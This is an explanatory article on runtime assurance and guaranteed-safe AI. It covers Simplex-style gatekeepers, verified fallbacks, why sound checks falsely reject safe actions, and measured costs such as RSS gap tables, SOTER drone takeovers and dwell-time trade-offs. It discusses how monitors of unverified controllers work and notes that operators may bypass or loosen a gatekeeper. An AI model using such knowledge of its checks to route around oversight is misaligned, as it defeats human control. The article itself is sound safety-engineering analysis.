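# The cost of conservative verified fallbacks in guaranteed-safe AI

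## What is a verified fallback?

A verified fallback is a simple control program, proved safe under stated assumptions, that takes over from a more capable program when nobody can show that the capable program's next action is safe. Aircraft, cars and robots already use such pairs. The capable half, called the advanced controller, may be a neural network, a large body of flight software or a human pilot, and engineers have no proof of how it will behave. The wider practice of monitoring an unverified controller as it runs and overriding it when needed is called runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), describes it as the emerging standard way to enforce safety in autonomous machines.

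In 2024 a group of AI researchers proposed a similar approach for far more general AI systems, called guaranteed-safe AI. A powerful, unverified AI may act only when a separate component, the gatekeeper, can show that the action is safe. Otherwise, a fallback takes over. The proof covers safety but not how much the guarded system gets done, and a correct gatekeeper can still block a lot of harmless work.

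### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for runtime assurance comes from the computer scientist Lui Sha, who called its principle "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with a sorting problem. An engineer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one, BubbleSort, that she has proved correct. The fast program can rearrange the list but cannot add, delete or alter entries, and a small verified checker tests whether its output is in order. If the output passes and arrives before a timer runs out, the system uses it. Otherwise, BubbleSort sorts the list. The system therefore always returns a sorted list, whatever the fast program does.

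A steering command is harder to check after the fact than a sorted list, and Sha concedes that in control applications it may be impossible to determine whether a command is correct. But engineers can often determine whether the simple controller could still handle the state that follows the command. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and allow every other command, even if its correctness can't be determined.

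The resulting Simplex architecture has an advanced controller, a verified fallback, and a decision module that switches between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) defines a state as admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. The recoverable set is a smaller set of admissible states from which the fallback can guarantee that the system stays in the set from then on. Inertia can make an admissible state unrecoverable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit anything, although no driver can prevent the crash.

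In their model, a car approaches a wall and can accelerate or brake by at most 1 m/s². Let *d* be the distance to the wall and *v* the speed towards it. The fallback is full braking, which stops the car in a distance of *v*²/2, so the recoverable set contains exactly the states where *v*² ≤ 2*d*. Suppose the car is 2 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 1.9 m/s, and the control cycle repeats every tenth of a second. In each cycle, the advanced controller proposes a command, and the decision module computes the state that the command would produce and looks up whether that state is recoverable.

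| Proposed command | Distance after 0.1 s | Speed after 0.1 s | Highest recoverable speed there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | 1.805 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.900 m/s | Fallback brakes instead |
| Coast | 1.810 m | 1.9 m/s | 1.903 m/s | Command goes through |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | 1.815 m | 1.8 m/s | 1.905 m/s | Command goes through |

The proof that this loop is safe is short. If the module lets a command through, the next state is recoverable because the module has just checked it. If the module blocks the command, the fallback keeps the next state recoverable. The proof doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so engineers can replace or retrain that controller without redoing the proof.

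For most machines, nobody can write the recoverable set as a formula. The decision module can instead simulate the fallback from the candidate state and check whether the path stays admissible until it reaches a known safe condition, such as a standstill. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter works this way. Its fallback is a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull, and the system starts it when the projected recovery path, plus a buffer, meets the terrain. In May 2016 the advanced controller was a student pilot, who lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. His aircraft went into a dive, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

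The system also needs a rule for returning control to the advanced controller. Mehmood and colleagues require a larger safety margin for returning to that controller than for leaving it, so that the system does not switch rapidly back and forth. Other designs keep the fallback in control until it has run for a fixed time or a human operator has looked at the problem. These choices affect how much performance is lost, since a single switch may last a fraction of a second or end the day's work.

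A recoverable set is always specific to a particular fallback. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated controller written for it and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. To get the benefit of both, the new controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope where the secondary one is stable. This rules out all flying outside that envelope, including some that the new controller might handle well.

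### Switching, correcting and refusing

Full braking is a large response to a command that broke the limit by only 0.1 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues note that abrupt switching can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant, and they describe a gentler alternative called active set invariance filtering. In each cycle, the system solves a small optimisation problem to find the safe command closest to the one the advanced controller proposed. It minimises ‖*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖², where *u*<sub>des</sub> is the proposed command and *u* ranges over the commands that satisfy the safety constraints. For the car above, with the same one-step check, the filter gives an acceleration of about 0.026 m/s², so the car nearly coasts and loses very little performance.

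Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) survey the same choice for systems that learn by trial and error in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They call the switch "action replacement" and the minimal correction "action projection". They note that projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist when the actions are discrete. Braking forces lie on a scale, but it is much less clear which safe action is closest to a given email or database command, so minimal correction is probably less useful for a software agent than for a car.

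A system can also refuse, which means blocking the action without replacing it. The closest method in the survey by Krasowski and colleagues is action masking, which removes unsafe actions before the learning system chooses but always leaves it another action to take. Refusal is easy to build because it needs no second controller, but it is safe only where inaction is safe. For the car, refusing the acceleration means coasting, which the table shows is safe for the next tenth of a second. Coasting for another cycle would bring the car to 1.62 metres at 1.9 m/s, above the highest recoverable speed there of 1.8 m/s. A gatekeeper that can only refuse would therefore have no safe move left after the first cycle.

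### The guaranteed-safe AI version

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testing can find unsafe behaviour but cannot rule it out. Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. One of their examples is a machine that synthesises DNA. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, the specification excludes sequences that could be used to make pathogens or toxins, and the verifier must show for each sequence that the risk is below a set bound.

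In the formal definition, π is the AI's policy, the rule by which it picks actions based on what it has observed and done so far, and *m* is the world model. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, *m*) a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability of harm. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permissible range. The definition therefore does not require absolute certainty. A sound upper bound on the probability of failure qualifies, and so do some weaker estimates that converge with more computation.

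As written, this definition applies to a whole policy, which engineers could in principle certify once, before deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow verification at run time, and they consider it a core feature of the approach that no output reaches the world without the verifier's approval. A gatekeeper does this run-time verification by checking each proposed action, with the verifier in the position that the decision module has in Simplex.

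Dalrymple and colleagues want operators to monitor a deployed system for signs that the world model is wrong, and to disable the AI if such signs appear. But disabling it is not always safe. For example, nobody should switch off the controller of a self-driving car in motion. They therefore ask for a "trustworthy backup system" that can bring the whole system to a safe state. They also suggest deploying an AI for a limited period, after which the system shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the AI passes verification again. In their sketch of a self-driving system, the backup has a more restricted specification than the main system and relies on weaker assumptions about the environment, so it guarantees less but works in a wider range of conditions.

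The trade-off is more explicit in the original plan of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024), who directed the agency's programme on the subject, proposed training policies that perform well in typical situations within particular domains, such as balancing an electricity grid. Each policy would have a "backup", and the system would switch to it whenever the verifier could not show that the main policy was safe. The backup would come with stronger guarantees in a wider variety of situations, while "trading off task performance".

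Verification can fail because the policy is dangerous, or because the policy is safe but the verifier could not find a proof. In either case, the system switches to the weaker policy.

### What a safety proof leaves open

In logicians' terms, a gatekeeper is sound if every action it admits is safe under its model, and complete if it admits every action that is safe under its model. If *A*<sub>safe</sub> is the set of safe actions in some situation and *A*<sub>ok</sub> is the set the gatekeeper admits, soundness means that *A*<sub>ok</sub> is a subset of *A*<sub>safe</sub>, and completeness means that *A*<sub>safe</sub> is a subset of *A*<sub>ok</sub>. Krasowski and colleagues require only soundness, so their safety function may classify a safe action as unsafe but must never classify an unsafe action as safe.

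A false rejection occurs when the gatekeeper blocks an action that would have been safe. In aviation, the resulting intervention is called a nuisance activation. False rejections can result from incompleteness or from an overly pessimistic world model, which would produce them even in a complete gatekeeper. Conservatism is the tendency to make false rejections by requiring a larger margin than is necessary for safety.

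Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A gatekeeper that rejects every action except doing nothing is sound wherever doing nothing is safe, because everything it admits is safe. A DNA synthesiser that never prints a sequence makes no pathogens, and a coding agent that never changes a file introduces no bugs. Such a gatekeeper even satisfies the central proposition of Krasowski and colleagues, that from a provably safe starting state there is always a sequence of provably safe actions, because the system can keep doing nothing. The proof is valid even though the system is worthless, so we can't tell from a proof of safety how useful the guarded system is.

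This gatekeeper would not be sound in a moving car or an aircraft, as the coasting example shows. The equivalent there is a decision module that always selects the fallback. That module is sound from every recoverable state, and it makes the system exactly as useful as its fallback. Sha presents this as a strength, since the fallback sets a minimum level of performance that engineers can raise by verifying a better fallback. That minimum varies by case. BubbleSort still sorts the list and the 747 control laws still fly the aircraft, but a roll and a 5g pull save the pilot's life without advancing his mission.

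A specification can require usefulness too. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" in a broad sense that allows for this, and their DNA example requires the system to accept sequences that benefit health, so a gatekeeper that rejected everything would fail. This approach works only as far as someone can write down what useful work is, which is easier for a power grid than for a general assistant. It also does not help when the proof fails, because control then passes to a fallback with a narrower specification, which may well omit the usefulness requirement.

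The usefulness of a guarded system has to be measured. The intervention rate is how often the gatekeeper rejects an action or switches to the fallback, per action, per hour or per task. The fallback share is the fraction of operating time that the fallback spends in control, and it can be large even when interventions are rare, if each one lasts a long time. The competitiveness ratio is the closest of the three to what an owner cares about. It is the value that the guarded system delivers divided by the value that the same system would deliver unguarded, so it is zero if the gatekeeper rejects everything.

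How much a gatekeeper for general AI would reject, and what would be lost as a result, are open questions. Whether operators would keep the gatekeeper in place depends on the answers. In a thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple writes that a system's safety does not matter unless people will accept the system as a substitute for less safe alternatives. Operators who think they lose too much by using a gatekeeper can bypass it, by switching it off or routing work around it, or loosen it, by changing its threshold, specification or scope so that it rejects less and guarantees less. The designers of Auto GCAS required that the pilot be able to do both, by turning the system off or selecting the level of protection.

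## Why does a sound gatekeeper reject safe actions?

The car and the wall were an easy case because nothing stops the car sooner than full braking, and the condition *v*² ≤ 2*d* describes exactly the states from which full braking stops the car in time. The decision module therefore blocked only commands that would have made a crash inevitable, so it was complete as well as sound.

Hobbs and colleagues use the term viability kernel for the largest set of states from which some controller could keep the system within its safety constraints forever. For the car and the wall, this equals the recoverable set of full braking. Usually the recoverable set is smaller, because one fallback can't do everything that the best possible controller could. The set that engineers have proved recoverable is often smaller still. If *V* is the viability kernel, *R* the recoverable set and *P* the proved set,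 then *P* ⊆ *R* ⊆ *V*.

A gatekeeper can rely only on *P*. Soundness requires *P* to lie inside *R*, but *P* can be much smaller than *R*. If an action leads to a state in *R* but outside *P*, blocking it is a false rejection whatever the advanced controller would have done next, because the fallback could still have kept the system safe. If the action leads to a state in *V* but outside *R*, the system can still stay safe, but only under the advanced controller, and nobody has verified that the controller would keep it safe.

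### A car certified for half its braking

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes can slow it at 8 m/s² after a delay of half a second. The distance it needs to stop is *vτ* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed, *τ* the delay and *a* the deceleration. This is 10 metres during the delay plus 25 metres of braking, or 35 metres. If the engineers can certify a deceleration of only 4 m/s², the braking distance in the calculation doubles to 50 metres, and the gatekeeper requires 60 metres in all. It therefore rejects any action that would bring the car closer than 60 metres at 20 m/s, even though the car could stop in time from 35 metres.

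When the car reaches the 60-metre mark, the fallback applies the brakes. If it applies them fully and they deliver their real 8 m/s², the car stops 25 metres short of the obstacle.

How often this happens depends on how the car normally drives. If the advanced controller usually starts to brake at 70 metres, the gatekeeper never intervenes. If it usually starts at 40 metres, which still leaves 5 metres to spare, the gatekeeper intervenes on every approach, even though the brakes, the proof and the gatekeeper are the same in both cases. The size of the 25-metre band is therefore of little use for predicting interventions unless we also know how much time the system would spend in it.

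The advanced controller could also learn to stay out of the band. To avoid triggering the fallback, it would have to slow to 16 m/s by the time it is 40 metres from the obstacle, whereas the real brakes would allow about 21.6 m/s. The log of interventions would then be empty, even though the car would be slower on every approach. The band widens with the square of the speed, from about 6 metres at 10 m/s to about 56 metres at 30 m/s.

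A car can also avoid an obstacle by swerving. Suppose the next lane is clear and the car needs to move 2 metres sideways. At a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s² this takes one second, during which the car travels 20 metres, so it needs about 30 metres including the delay. Between 30 and 35 metres from the obstacle, the car can swerve but can't stop in time. Those states lie in the viability kernel but outside the recoverable set of a fallback that can only brake. The difference grows with speed, because braking distance rises with the square of speed while swerving distance rises in proportion to it. At 30 m/s, this car needs about 71 metres to stop but only 45 to swerve.

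Designers still have reason to prefer a fallback that only brakes, because swerving is harder to prove safe. The proof has to show that the next lane is clear and will stay clear. The physics is also harder. As Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, any grip the tyres use for turning is unavailable for stopping.

### How the proved set shrinks

One reason engineers certify 4 m/s² for brakes that can deliver 8 is that it simplifies the mathematics. When they can't write down the recoverable set exactly, they look for a simpler shape that fits inside it. A common choice is an ellipse defined by a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling while the fallback is in control. Because this quantity can't rise, the system can't leave the ellipse.

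Hobbs and colleagues consider a damped weight on a spring, whose position *x* and speed *v* must both stay between −1 and 1. Their ellipse, 1.2*x*² + 0.2*xv* + 1.1*v*² ≤ 1, is a valid safe set, but by area it covers only about three-quarters of the states from which the weight would stay within its limits. They warn that in complex systems with many dimensions, sets of this kind may greatly underestimate the largest safe set. This is partly because shortfalls in width compound with each added dimension. A shape with 90% of the true width in every direction covers 81% of the area in two dimensions, but only 35% of the volume in ten.

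Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a Simplex system, such as the path-following robot they tested, is unsafe if its estimate of the recoverable set is too large. If the estimate is too small, the decision module switches to the fallback too early. They add that a single Lyapunov function that has to work for every operating condition gives a particularly small set, because the worst condition limits the set for all the others.

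Engineers may also have chosen 4 m/s² because the brakes don't always deliver 8. Koopman and colleagues list things that can weaken a car's braking without warning, including overheated or wet brakes, cold tyres, worn pads and shallow tread. The slope and surface of the road matter even more. If ice cuts the deceleration to 1 m/s², the car in the example needs 210 metres instead of 35. A gatekeeper with one fixed rule for all roads would have to require 210 metres on dry tarmac as well. Koopman and colleagues doubt that people would want to use a car that followed such a worst-case rule. They also object to choosing a "worst" value that is only usually true, because they think it just hides the problem.

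The calculation that predicts where the system might go can also add error. To allow for uncertainty, a verifier tracks a set of possible states, and after each step it usually encloses that set in a simple shape such as a box. The box includes some states that the system can't reach, and the next step treats them as reachable. Specialists call this the wrapping effect. For example, if a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is about 1.41 times as wide. If a verifier draws a new box after every such turn, then after eight turns the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. The gatekeeper will reject the action if an obstacle lies inside the box, even if the obstacle is well outside the square.

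The decision module must also allow for what might happen between checks. In the wall example, it checked the state that the proposed command would produce. The design by Mehmood and colleagues instead assumes the robots take the worst possible actions for one control period, and it shrinks the recoverable set by the largest change that could result. For the car at 20 m/s, a period of 0.1 seconds adds at least 2 metres to the required 60, and a period of one second adds at least 20. A slow check therefore reduces performance, because it forces a longer period and so a larger margin.

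A sound gatekeeper must reject an action when its check doesn't finish in time. Jäger and colleagues describe designs that verify each sequence of commands while the machine is running and return to a stored safe plan if the check times out. Their own design does most of the computation in advance. Its decision module takes 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 milliseconds at worst, about 150 times as long, so a time limit based on the average would sometimes expire before the module finished. Timeouts depend on how hard a situation is to analyse, which may have little to do with how dangerous it is. They probably cluster in complicated situations, where the advanced controller's skill is most useful.

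Finally, the specification may demand more than safety requires. Mehmood and colleagues study robots that move in groups and can't coordinate their plans. A condition for two neighbours limits the combined effect of their actions, which neither robot can check alone. The designers therefore split the limit in half and give each robot its own share. The original condition holds if both robots keep to their shares, but it can also hold when one of them does not. Suppose two robots may approach each other at a combined 1 m/s, so each may contribute up to 0.5 m/s. A robot that moves at 0.8 m/s towards a stationary neighbour exceeds its share, even though the pair stays within the combined limit.

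### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Engineers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, tried to write a safety rule for self-driving cars that would avoid this effect. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It was meant to be sound, meaning that it matches how people interpret a driver's legal duty of care, and efficiently verifiable. It was also meant to be useful, meaning that it leads to agile driving rather than an overly defensive style that confuses other drivers and blocks traffic.

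Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to ensure that a self-driving car never causes an accident, provided that other road users behave within reasonable limits. They don't aim for absolute safety because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't prevent the cars around it from hitting it, and a rule against ever being in that position "amounts to staying in the parking lot". Their example of a valid rule that isn't useful is that a car may change lanes only if nobody else would have to adjust their speed. In most societies, they argue, a car that followed this rule would be over-cautious and block traffic.

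For one car following another, RSS assumes that the front car may suddenly brake at up to *a*<sub>max,brake</sub>. The rear car may go on accelerating at up to *a*<sub>max,accel</sub> for a response time *ρ*, after which it brakes at *a*<sub>min,brake</sub> or harder. With *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> as the speeds of the rear and front cars, the minimum safe distance is

*d*<sub>min</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*a*<sub>max,accel</sub>*ρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *ρa*<sub>max,accel</sub>)² / 2*a*<sub>min,brake</sub> − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / 2*a*<sub>max,brake</sub>,

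or zero if the result is negative. When the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car has to brake after its response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again. The rule therefore works much like a Simplex system whose fallback is braking.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the parameters control the trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and they want regulators to set the values. One parameter, *a*<sub>max,brake</sub>, is the assumed limit on how hard the car in front can brake, since the true limit is unknown. A high value covers more cases but leads to very defensive driving. If the value is infinite, the rear car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still.

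Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an open software library that implements RSS, suggests starting values of 1 second for the response time, 3.5 m/s² for acceleration, and 4 and 8 m/s² for the two braking limits. The table applies the formula to two cars, both travelling at 20 m/s, and adds one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Response time of 1 s, both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 20 m |
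| Rear car may manage only 4 m/s² | 45 m |
| Rear car may also accelerate at 3.5 m/s² before it responds (Intel's starting values) | 66 m |
| Front car may brake at 12 m/s² | 74 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 91 m |

Intel cites a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h, which gives 36 metres here. A driver who kept exactly to that rule would constantly break the RSS limit set by Intel's values. Intel concedes that the parameters may need adjusting "to allow reasonable driving". It also notes that modern cars can brake at 12 m/s², so even 66 metres is not enough for every car on the road.

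The need for usefulness is clearest in Intel's values for sideways movement. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3-metre lane has half a metre between its side and the lane line. For two such cars to pass each other in adjacent lanes, the assumptions must not allow either to drift more than half a metre before it corrects itself. With a response time of two seconds, the assumed sideways acceleration must be very small. Intel chose 0.2 m/s², with a correction of 0.8 m/s², which gives a drift of exactly half a metre. It acknowledges that much higher sideways accelerations are physically possible, but chose 0.2 because with a much larger value, a car could not legally drive alongside another.

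Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, tested a closely related rule on recorded American traffic, which gives some idea of how often such a rule would interfere with ordinary driving. Their rule assumes that both cars brake at 8 m/s² and that the rear car holds its speed until it reacts, so at equal speeds the safe distance is speed multiplied by reaction time. They compared this distance with the measured gaps for 6,101 vehicles on a highway and 2,442 on a boulevard, leaving out gaps more than five times the safe distance.

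At a reaction time of 2 seconds, the value chosen for human drivers, 61% of the highway observations and 52% of the boulevard observations fell below the safe distance. At 0.3 seconds, the estimate for an automated car, the shares dropped to 1.1% and 3.3%. Varying the automated car's reaction time between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds changed these results only slightly. Merges caused more problems. Immediately after another car merged in front, the gap was too short for the automated car in 14% of cases on the highway and 11% on the boulevard.

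These figures estimate how often a gatekeeper would object to a car that drove exactly as people do, not how often it would intervene on a real guarded car, which could adjust its driving. They also assume that the rear car can brake as hard as the front car. Under that assumption, the rule requires a gap of only 6 metres at 20 m/s with a 0.3-second reaction time. If engineers certified the rear car for braking at 4 m/s² instead of 8, the required gap would rise to 31 metres. That is much closer to the 40 metres required with a 2-second reaction time, so much of the improvement from fast reactions would probably disappear.

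### Margins that protect and margins that don't

Rejecting an action can be sensible even if the action would have turned out to be safe. Someone who follows 10 metres behind a lorry at 20 m/s will arrive safely if the lorry never brakes hard. In more than half of the driving that Althoff and Lösch analysed, the following distance was too short for a human reaction time, yet Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of human driving. A safe distance protects against rare events, so the extra distance usually turns out to have been unnecessary.

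This kind of margin differs from waste because the rejected action could cause harm in some situation consistent with everything the engineers know. In the braking example, suppose they certified 4 m/s² because worn or wet brakes sometimes deliver no more than that. The 60-metre rule will then prevent a crash on some wet day, and the only ways to shorten it are to find out more about the brakes or to accept more risk. Suppose instead that the brakes always deliver 8 m/s², and the engineers chose 4 because they could not complete a proof for anything higher. The extra 25 metres then protect against nothing in the model, and a better proof could remove them without weakening the guarantee. The two gatekeepers would intervene at the same moments, so nobody could use a log of interventions to tell them apart.

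By this test, the losses from fitting an ellipse inside the recoverable set, from the wrapping effect and from timeouts on safe actions are artefacts of the proof. Allowances for ice, worn brakes and unknown drivers protect against real uncertainty, and the corresponding unknowns are far larger for a general AI agent. A weak fallback causes a third kind of loss. If the car can only brake and the obstacle is 32 metres away, it really would crash under the fallback, so improving the proof would not help, but improving the fallback would.

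*Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP* (Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff, 2023) used a theorem prover to check RSS and reports that substantially smaller distances met the same safety goals, so some of the original distance was unnecessary. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which also used a theorem prover, reports a proof that RSS is both safe and optimal for cars travelling in line. The two results need not conflict, because a distance is optimal only under particular assumptions about what the cars know and how they may respond.

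The allowance for acceleration, about 21 of the 66 metres in the table, is there partly because the software might not anticipate every acceleration and partly because one simple rule applies to every car. It hardly seems necessary when no acceleration is planned, and Intel considered dropping it in such cases. Intel kept it because the software would otherwise have to account for every unintended acceleration, such as rolling down a slope, and because the distance would apply regardless of the planned speed if regulators adopted the formula.

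One argument for keeping some of the waste is that the proof's assumptions can fail. Crisafulli and colleagues list the assumptions behind RSS, including that sensors are perfect, that nobody mistakes a pedestrian for a car, and that every car stays in its lane. None of these always holds. If a sensor overestimates the distance to the obstacle by 10 metres, the unneeded 25 metres in the braking example would prevent a crash that the proof did not cover. But accidental margin may not help in the cases where the model is wrong. Koopman and colleagues found that the original RSS formula, despite its caution, could give too short a distance when the rear car brakes much better than the front car. The formula compares only the cars' final stopping positions, but the rear car can hit the front car before they stop.

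Althoff and Lösch give a numerical example of this. A car travelling at 30 m/s is 20 metres behind one travelling at 20 m/s. The front car brakes at 3 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 10 m/s² after one second. Calculated from stopping distances alone, the rear car stops almost 12 metres behind the front car. But after two seconds the rear car would already be a metre past the front car, so the cars would have collided. The proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues excluded such cases by assuming that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. Koopman and colleagues add a term to the formula to cover these cases, which increases the required distance and provides real additional protection.

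The engineers of Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-avoidance system, measured how early an intervention can come before the person in control regards it as a nuisance. According to Hobbs and colleagues, pilots in a 1995 study flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated the timing afterwards. From the results, the engineers decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. The braking gatekeeper intervenes 25 metres early, which at 20 m/s is 1.25 seconds, so it would meet this limit. But the limit was meant to ensure that the system acts only after an alert pilot would have acted, and the gatekeeper would brake one second before a driver who normally brakes at 40 metres.

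## How often do fallbacks take over, and what does it cost?

The cost of a gatekeeper depends on how often the fallback takes over, how long it stays in control, and how much less it gets done in that time. We can combine these into an estimate of what a guarded system is worth per hour:

guarded value = (1 − *φ*)·*V*<sub>A</sub> + *φ*·*V*<sub>B</sub> − *ν*·*c* − *k*

Here *φ* is the fallback share, and *V*<sub>A</sub> and *V*<sub>B</sub> are the values per hour under the advanced controller and under the fallback. The fallback takes over *ν* times an hour, and each takeover reduces the value by *c*, for example by wearing parts or interrupting a task. The last term, *k*, is the hourly cost of checking, for example for extra computers or staff.

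Suppose a robot is worth $100 an hour under its advanced controller and $40 under its fallback. The fallback takes over twice an hour and is in control 5% of the time. Each takeover costs $1, and the gatekeeper's checks cost $3 an hour. With the gatekeeper, the robot is worth 95 + 2 − 2 − 3 = $92 an hour. Without the gatekeeper, the robot would be worth $100 an hour if it had no accidents. If accidents cost $10 an hour on average, the robot would be worth $90, so the owner would do slightly better with the gatekeeper, provided that it prevents all of them. If accidents cost less than $8 an hour, the owner would do better without the gatekeeper.

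With two takeovers an hour and a 5% fallback share, each takeover lasts 90 seconds. The robot loses 1.5 in output during that time, and the switching cost raises the total loss to 2.5 per takeover. At that loss per takeover, the guarded robot remains the better choice up to 2.8 takeovers an hour. The owner can reduce the loss by making takeovers rarer or shorter, or by building a better fallback.

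*V*<sub>A</sub> has to come from a robot with the gatekeeper in place. Otherwise the formula would leave out any performance lost because the advanced controller always works more slowly to avoid interventions, like the car that slows early for the obstacle.

### Drones in a simulated city

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) reports most of these numbers for a drone that patrols a simulated city. SOTER is a programming framework for building Simplex systems, and the drone's software contains three of them. One protects the route planner, one protects the steering between waypoints, and one lands the drone before its battery runs out. The advanced controller for steering comes with PX4, an open-source autopilot. It flies the drone fast, but at high speed the drone overshoots and sometimes hits a building. The fallback is a slower controller that a verification tool generated.

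On a short course between four points, the drone took 10 seconds on average with the advanced controller alone, 14 seconds with the guarded system and 24 seconds with the fallback alone. If the drone's value depends on how many courses it completes, the guarded system delivers 10/14, or 71%, of what the unguarded one does when it doesn't crash. If both controllers flew at their usual average speeds and switching added no delay, the formula implies that the fallback was in control for roughly half of the 14 seconds.

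Fallbacks were in control for much less of a longer test. Desai and colleagues ran the simulation for 104 hours, in which the drone flew about 1,500 kilometres between randomly chosen points. A fallback took over 109 times, about once an hour, and the advanced controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. If the fallback was as slow relative to the advanced controller as on the short course, a 4% share would reduce the drone's output by only about 2%. The short course probably kept the drone close to obstacles for much more of the flight. Both tests used the same kind of software, so a fallback share measured on one task may be a poor guide to another.

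Desai and colleagues describe the 109 takeovers as cases in which a fallback avoided a potential failure, but the drone would not necessarily have crashed in all of them without it. At regular intervals, the decision module computes where the drone could go under any possible command. It switches to the fallback if any of those paths is unsafe, even if the advanced controller is about to turn away from the wall. Counting the false rejections would require replaying each case without the fallback.

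The average also combines takeovers of very different lengths. When the drone drifts too close to a building, the fallback steers it back and returns control. When the battery runs low, the fallback lands the drone, and the advanced controller can't resume until the battery is at least 85% charged. Desai and colleagues also set the landing threshold cautiously. They based it on the charge needed to land from the greatest height the drone reaches, even when it is flying lower, because they could calculate that figure in advance. They don't say how many of the 109 takeovers came from the battery system, but a few of those could account for much of the fallback's time.

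The drone also crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. Each time, the decision module had ordered the switch, but the computer did not run the fallback soon enough. The safety proof assumes that the fallback runs on schedule, which the simulation's operating system doesn't guarantee. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes because it does guarantee this. A comparison between the system as tested and an unguarded drone would have to count these crashes as well as the takeovers. Desai and colleagues also flew the software on a real drone, but they give no takeover rate for those flights.

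### Rapid switching and dwell time

A decision module with a single threshold can switch rapidly between the advanced controller and the fallback. The advanced controller pushes the system over the threshold, the fallback brings it back, and the advanced controller pushes it over again. With a control cycle of a tenth of a second, this could happen five times a second, or 18,000 times an hour. Even if each switch lost only 0.01 in the units of the first example, the total loss would be 180 an hour, more than the robot earns. Rapid switching can also be dangerous, because a system that is stable under either controller alone can become unstable when it alternates between them.

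Like the design by Mehmood and colleagues, SOTER reduces the problem by returning control to the advanced controller only when the drone is in a smaller, safer region. From there, no command can take the drone out of the safe region within two checking intervals, so the advanced controller keeps control for at least one. The fallback must also be guaranteed to bring the drone into the smaller region eventually, or the advanced controller might never regain control. In a sample program, Desai and colleagues set the interval to 150 milliseconds, so the one-interval minimum alone would still allow control to switch to the fallback and back about three times a second. A longer interval would slow the switching, but it would also make the fallback take over further from the obstacles and keep control for longer.

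Another solution is a minimum dwell time, which keeps the fallback in control for at least a set period after each takeover. This limits the switching rate. A dwell time of 12 seconds, for example, allows at most 300 takeovers an hour. But it also lengthens every takeover that could have ended sooner. If a robot needs 60 takeovers an hour and each could end in 2 seconds, the fallback is in control about 3% of the time. With the 12-second dwell time, that rises to 20%.

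In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) measured how much this can reduce performance. Their simulated robot had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path, as a delivery robot on a pavement might. The advanced controller was a neural network, and the fallback was a simple steering rule limited to 0.5 m/s, half the robot's top speed.

To choose the dwell time, they simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting positions on 100 random paths, almost 1.2 million runs in all. They counted the robot as recovered once it had stayed within 10 centimetres of the path for 1.5 seconds. The slowest recovery from any position where the decision module might switch to the fallback took 12.45 seconds, so they kept the fallback in control for that long after every takeover.

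They then ran each controller 30 times on a gently curving track and 30 times on a track with square corners. The table shows these results and those for the drone's short course. The last column is the competitiveness ratio, with value measured by speed and nothing deducted for accidents.

| Test | Advanced controller alone | Guarded system | Fallback alone | Competitiveness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
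| Drone, short course | 10 s | 14 s | 24 s | 0.71 |
| Robot, square corners | 0.730 m/s | 0.492 m/s | 0.490 m/s | 0.67 |
| Robot, gentle curves | 0.544 m/s | 0.543 m/s | 0.498 m/s | 1.00 |

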